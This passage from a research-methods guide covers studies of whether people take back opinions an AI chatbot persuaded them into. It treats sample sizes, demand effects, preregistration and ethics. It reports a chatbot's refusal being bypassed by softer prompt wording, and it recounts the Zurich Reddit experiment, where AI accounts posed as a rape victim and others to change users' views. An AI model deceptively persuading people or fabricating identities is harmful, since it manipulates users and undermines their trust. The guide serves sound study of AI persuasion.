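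If he picks 48, he may have kept the traffic figures and dropped whatever depended on the missing findings, which would be the most careful response. He may also have chosen a middle number to avoid deciding. In two studies that Benjamin and colleagues review, people read about a risky choice described in terms of lives saved, lives lost or both. With both descriptions, the share who took the risk fell between the shares for each description alone. Druckman treated this middle figure as people's preference without any framing. McNeil, Pauker and Tversky said only that seeing both might be more helpful because it draws attention to the good and the bad.

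The same caution applies to Karim's 48. Researchers can ask him which parts of the conversation he still relies on, and look at how answers like his are spread across the group. If most people who choose a number between their old and new ratings land within a point of the middle, they are probably compromising. If their numbers vary, and those who still trust more of the chatbot's evidence stay closer to their new rating, they have more likely weighed what they heard.

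## Planning a full study: size, safeguards and ethics

A study needs only a few dozen people per group to show that a chatbot raised support for a congestion charge by 10 points, but several hundred per group to show that people would take back 4 of those points. Some of these participants stay unaware of the influence until the follow-up ends. Researchers have to decide on sample size and ethics together, because most ways of being more open with participants also change how many the study needs.

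### The protocol in order

For the congestion charge, a complete study would run like this:

1. **Baseline.** Participants give consent, pass an attention check and rate the charge among a dozen other subjects. They also say what kinds of influence from an AI they would accept.
2. **Exposure.** At least two weeks later, chance assigns each person to a chatbot that argues for the charge or to one that talks about gardening.
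3. **First measurement.** Everyone rates the charge again.
4. **Reveal or neutral text.** A second random draw decides who reads the reveal, or the control group's version of it, and who reads an equally long text about something harmless. Both texts end with comprehension questions.
5. **Reflection.** Everyone gets the same short prompt, unless the study is large enough to randomise it.
6. **Second measurement.** Everyone rates the charge once more. These ratings give the total shift T, the surviving shift S and the withdrawn shift W.
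7. **Follow-up.** A month later, participants rate the charge in a survey that doesn't mention the chatbot.
8. **Full debriefing.** Everyone learns what the study did and why, including the control group, and can withdraw their data.

Questions about remembered ratings and the screen showing the old and new ratings side by side come after the second measurement. Participants who haven't had the reveal should see both only after the follow-up rating.

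Each random draw should happen as late as possible. If the draw for the reveal takes place after the chat, people who quit during the chat can't create a difference between the groups with and without a reveal. Exclusions should happen before the first draw. Before assigning anyone to a group, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr turned away 56 people who gave an incoherent answer to a warm-up question and 53 who failed both attention checks.

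They also tested whether their chatbot would follow its instructions. When they asked it to argue for a flat tax even if people on lower incomes paid more, it refused in 5 of 10 trial runs. After they softened the wording slightly, it argued for the tax in all 10. Without that test, some participants in the persuasion group would not have encountered any persuasion.

### How many people

The number of people needed in each of the four groups is

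n = 4 × s² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ W²

Here s is the spread in the final ratings that the baseline does not explain. The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means that four out of five such studies would detect a withdrawn shift of size W. The formula includes a 4 because W combines four averages, each with its own chance error.

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and correlate at 0.8 with the baseline. Then s = 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15. Detecting a withdrawn shift of W = 4 points requires n = 4 × 225 × 7.85 ÷ 16, or about 442 people per group. For a total shift of T = 10 points, the multiplier is 2 instead of 4 because the estimate uses only two averages, so n = 2 × 225 × 7.85 ÷ 100, or about 36. The withdrawn shift needs about twelve times as many people per group, partly because its estimate uses twice as many averages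 but mostly because a 4-point shift is harder to detect than a 10-point one.

| What the study should detect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Total shift of 10 points, baseline correlation 0.8 | 36 | 72 |
| Withdrawn shift of 4 points, baseline correlation 0.8 | 442 | 1,768 |
| Withdrawn shift of 4 points, baseline correlation 0.67 | 675 | 2,700 |
| Withdrawn shift of 4 points, no baseline | 1,227 | 4,908 |
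| Withdrawn shift of 4 points at a follow-up to which 70% return, baseline correlation 0.8 | 632 recruited | 2,528 |

A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed that baseline attitudes would explain 45% of the variation in final attitudes, which is a correlation of about 0.67. Their participants' starting attitudes had a standard deviation of 25.7, so the assumed standard deviation of 25 is realistic. A pilot study with the actual questions is the best way to estimate both figures.

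The table also shows how many fewer participants a study needs if it asks a baseline question. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston recommended in 2021 that researchers ask one whenever possible, because they found little sign that it distorts results. But *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* points out that this advice rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. Even so, recruiting 3,000 more people to avoid a distortion is hard to justify when the study could measure it by leaving the question out for some participants.

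The first rating can reduce the required sample size further. The study randomly assigns people to get the reveal after they give that rating, so the analysis can adjust for it when estimating W. It can't do this for T, because the chat has already affected the rating. If two ratings a few minutes apart correlate at 0.9, the study needs only 234 people per group to estimate W. But if giving the first rating makes people reluctant to change their answer, and W shrinks from 4 points to 3, the number rises to 415 and most of the saving is lost. Planning for 442 is therefore safer.

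The follow-up is harder to plan. Recruiting 632 people per group leaves 442 if 70% return, but that is enough only if W is still 4 points a month later. If the shift and W have both halved by then, the study needs four times as many people, or about 2,523 recruits per group. Few teams can afford 10,000 participants in total. With 632 recruits per group, the follow-up can still show whether withdrawal has turned into a strong rebound, but it can't measure a 2-point W with any precision.

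Even on the first day, W is easier to detect than to measure precisely. With 442 people per group and an estimate of 4 points, the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.8 points. Such a result shows that people took back some of the 10-point shift, but the amount could be anywhere from about an eighth to two-thirds of it.

### What a small budget can do without

Extra versions of the reveal, the reflection prompt and the follow-up schedule should be cut first, because the four basic groups can answer the main question without them. Each further cut requires an assumption.

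| Groups left out | Total needed | What the study can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,768 | |
| Control group with the reveal | about 480 | Whether the news about the AI lowers support even among people whom no AI persuaded |
| Both control groups | 442 | How large the total shift was, as well as the effect of the news |
| Both groups without a reveal | about 250 | Whether the shift would have shrunk within minutes anyway, and how long it lasts when nobody explains it |

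Dropping the control group that gets the reveal reduces the sample more than dropping any other single group, but it is risky because the reveal alone can account for most of the apparent withdrawal.

Leaving out both groups without a reveal is usually the better choice. Everyone rates the charge before and after the reveal, so the first ratings give T, the second give S, and the control group shows how far the news and the repeated question move people on their own. The total of 250 again assumes that the two ratings correlate at 0.9, and also that people are willing to contradict the number they have just given. This version also has an ethical advantage because every participant who talked to the persuasive chatbot learns about it the same day.

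### Participants who want to help

Demand effects could account for part of the withdrawn shift. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) proposes creating such effects on purpose. Some participants read that the researchers expect a higher answer than usual, and others read that the researchers expect a lower one. If these statements affect participants more than their own guesses about what the researchers expect, the answer they would have given without guessing lies between the two groups' results.

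De Quidt and colleagues tested how much researchers' stated expectations change people's answers, using about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. When the researchers said they expected some participants to give more and others to give less, the two groups' answers differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average. When they instead told participants that giving more or less would be doing them a favour, the gap grew to 0.6 standard deviations.

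"Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand" concludes that demand effects in typical experiments are probably modest, with bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations. On the congestion charge scale, that is about 3 points, which matters little for a 10-point shift but a great deal for a withdrawn shift of 4 points.

Researchers can therefore measure the gap in their own study by adding a hint to the reveal, as in the earlier test for demand effects. Some participants get a hint to keep their new rating, and others get a hint to return to their old one. Each hint can truthfully state what one member of the team expects, as long as the team includes someone who holds each view. Suppose the exposed group averages 60 without a reveal, 57.5 with a reveal and a hint to keep the new rating, and 54.5 with a reveal and a hint to return to the old one, while the control group stays at 50 throughout.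 W then lies between 2.5 and 5.5 points, so a wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain all of it. If the two averages with a reveal were 60.5 and 51.5, W could be anything from −0.5 to 8.5, and the researchers couldn't claim that people had withdrawn anything.

These bounds have sampling error, so each needs a confidence interval. They also assume that people comply with a hint rather than defy it. De Quidt and colleagues found that people complied on average, but their participants hadn't just learned that a machine had tried to steer them. People who have just learned this may resist any further push, even from someone else. Researchers can recruit fewer participants by putting the hint in one extra question at the end of the session. In the 2018 experiments, asking the same people again in this way gave similar bounds to using separate groups.

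In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested how much demand changes an experiment's result. In five surveys with more than 12,000 people, they repeated well-known political science experiments and told a random subset of participants the hypothesis. They compared each experiment's effect between participants who were told the hypothesis and those who weren't, which is the same kind of double difference as W. Knowing the hypothesis made no detectable difference. Even a 25-cent bonus for confirming it increased the effects only in some samples.

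*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) recounts Sood's suggestion that people fail to help researchers because they aren't reading carefully. Mummolo and Peterson's data partly support this, since many participants couldn't pick out the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it. A study of endorsement can't rely on inattention to prevent such help, because it uses comprehension questions to make sure that people have understood the reveal. In de Quidt and colleagues' representative panel, attentive people responded more strongly to the hints.

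Later work still points mostly towards small demand effects. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether an ill-intentioned researcher could produce a false result by pushing two groups in opposite directions. In three different pools of participants, even strong pushes did not remove or reverse the effects they studied. In a 2026 review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that good design is normally enough to guard against the problem. These findings are solid evidence about whether an effect exists and its direction, but weaker evidence about an effect of 4 points on a 100-point scale. Mummolo and Peterson make an exception for very small effects, and their most pessimistic calculation allows for a distortion of 2 or 3 points on such a scale.

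### Fixing the analysis in advance

A study like this can produce many results, so researchers should preregister which one is the main one. The plan should give the outcome (W in scale points at the second measurement), the exact text of the reveal and every rule for excluding people. It should also include the analysis code, tested on invented data, because a written plan alone doesn't prevent a mismatch like the one Retraction Watch reported in the conspiracy dialogue study.

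Suppose the researchers also want to test how many people choose their old number on the side-by-side screen, and how much the reveal lowers the price people put on another chat. With three independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. The Holm correction, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used, brings it back to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 3, the next with 0.05 ÷ 2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. With p-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first result is significant, because 0.03 is above 0.025. A study that needs W to pass at the 2.5% level should plan for 535 people per group instead of 442.

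A company can't show that people stood by everything its chatbot told them just by finding that W is not significantly different from zero. With 100 people per group, an estimate of 1 point would have an interval from about −5 to 7, so people could still have taken back most of a 10-point shift.

An equivalence test presumes that an effect is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. Researchers decide beforehand how large a withdrawal would have to be to matter, then check whether the 90% interval lies entirely within that limit on both sides of zero. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used this test to rule out an effect of their AI label larger than 3.7 points, since the interval ran from −1.97 to 2.08.

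Showing that W lies within limits of 2 points either side of zero would require about 1,927 people per group, even if its true value is exactly zero. Limits of 4 points would require 482, but researchers could then report "no withdrawal" when people had taken back nearly 40% of the shift. Readers should therefore check the limits before accepting that conclusion.

Dropout can undermine any of these results. When return rates differ, researchers can use the trimming method for follow-ups to bound T and S separately. Assuming the worst about every missing person usually gives bounds too wide to be useful. If 30% of participants are missing and each could have answered anything from 0 to 100, the bounds on W are 120 points apart.

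Researchers can learn more by calculating how unusual the missing people would have to be for W to be zero. Suppose 30% of exposed people leave after the reveal, and those who stay give an average rating of 56, compared with 60 without a reveal. For W to be zero, the people who left would have had to average about 69, or 13 points more than those who stayed. A gap that large is hard to believe if the leavers' first ratings were similar to everyone else's. This calculation accounts for dropouts in only one group, so researchers should repeat it for the others.

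### Leaving people misled

The exposed group that gets no reveal has to stay unaware of the influence until the follow-up. If Karim is in that group, he may spend a month recommending the congestion charge to his neighbours because of a conversation that left out four unfavourable findings, and the researchers will knowingly keep this from him.

One way to reduce the problem is to misled fewer people.

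The four groups don't have to be the same size. If the researchers put only 221 people in the exposed group without a reveal and enlarge the other three groups to 663 each, W is as precise as with 442 in every group. This halves the number of people who are exposed without a reveal. It requires 442 more participants in total, and everyone added is either in a control group or gets the reveal on the first day.

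Consent can also be more honest without giving the design away. Participants can agree to incomplete disclosure, which means that they know the researchers are holding something back and when they will hear it:

> You will chat with an AI system about a public issue. We can't explain the full purpose until the study ends on 30 June, because knowing it could change your answers. We will then explain everything, and you can remove your data. If you want to know sooner, you can leave at any time and read the explanation immediately.

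A franker version would add a warning that the AI may try to persuade people. But if such a warning halved W, as it roughly halved the attitude change in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the study would need 1,766 people per group instead of 442. An ethics committee might reasonably ask for the franker version if the subject is someone's health and accept the vaguer one if it is a road toll.

The choice of topic also affects both participants' safety and what the study can measure. Akbulut and colleagues used invented products, so nobody could go on to buy something risky because of the chat. They also kept participants from leaving the browser window to look up the invented charities. Invented topics protect people well but suit a study of endorsement badly, because nobody has an old view of an invented supplement to return to. A real topic with low stakes, such as a policy that no government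 is about to decide on, is a better compromise. If someone calls a referendum on the charge during the study, the researchers should debrief everyone before the vote, even if they lose the follow-up.

Researchers should correct false statements sooner than one-sided ones. They should tell the chatbot to make only accurate claims. Models sometimes make things up anyway, so researchers should also check the conversations the same day. Anyone who read a false claim should get a correction within hours, whether or not they have had the reveal. The correction can say that a figure was wrong without mentioning the chatbot's aim. It may lower support for the charge, but it does so in both exposed groups. If the claim could affect someone's health or money, the researchers should explain everything to that person immediately and accept the loss of data.

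The final debriefing should include a comprehension check too. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz, which makes it harder for participants to miss that a charity doesn't exist. Allowing participants to withdraw their data can bias the results, because those who most resent the influence may be the most likely to withdraw. Researchers should honour every request, report the number of withdrawals in each group and treat these people as dropouts when calculating bounds.

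### The Reddit experiment

In April 2025, users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, learned that AI had written some of the replies. Researchers from the University of Zurich had spent months testing whether language models could change users' views, without obtaining their consent. They posted more than 1,700 comments from over a dozen accounts, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

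The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university's ethics committee had raised concerns in advance. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the committee called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. The moderators learned of the experiment only after data collection had ended. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the moderators also accused the researchers of having begun to tailor comments to individual users without a new ethical review.

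The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers later apologised and said they would not publish.

Research without consent is sometimes acceptable. An interviewee in Horizons' *Point of view* would allow it when the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, the knowledge is valuable enough to justify the study, and participants are told as soon as possible and can remove their data. Research inside a community also needs permission from whoever runs it. The Zurich experiment clearly did not have that permission, and another method could probably have answered its question. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on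 a downloaded copy of the forum. A copy can't show how live users react, but a study of volunteers who had agreed to incomplete disclosure could have.

The forum's users had asked for other people to change their minds, and an invented life story is false evidence. A user who reconsidered a view because a survivor of sexual assault disagreed with it loses that reason on learning that there was no survivor. Such users are among the most likely to want their old view back. The experiment may also have harmed users whose views didn't change. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

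### A checklist for published claims

Suppose a headline announces that four in ten people reject the opinions an AI gave them. These questions help in judging the study behind it:

1. **Did chance decide who talked to the AI?** If people chose for themselves, the study can't show that the AI changed anything.
2. **Did people rate the subject itself again after learning about the influence?** Anger at a chatbot, or a low opinion of its advice, is a different measurement.
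3. **What did the reveal tell them?** The paper should print the exact words and report how many people could answer questions about them.
4. **Did a control group hear the news too?** If not, part of the drop may come from dislike of the campaign.
5. **How many scale points did people take back, and how wide is the interval?** A percentage of a tiny shift means little.
6. **Does "four in ten" count people or points?** An average 40% reversal can also mean that everyone kept most of the change.
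7. **Could a wish to please the researchers explain the drop?** Look for a test with hints in opposite directions, and compare the gap with the size of the withdrawal.
8. **Who is missing from the analysis?** Exclusions after the exposure, and departures after the reveal, deserve the most suspicion.
9. **Did the researchers fix the outcome, exclusions and code before seeing the data?** If they tested ten outcomes and report one, the p-value is misleading.
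10. **Did the withdrawal last?** A rating from two minutes after an unpleasant surprise may not be the person's settled view.
11. **What did the AI actually write?** Without transcripts, nobody can tell whether people rejected a deception or an accurate argument they disliked.
12. **If the claim is that people did not mind, how large a withdrawal could the study have missed?** The answer should be a number of points that the researchers chose in advance.
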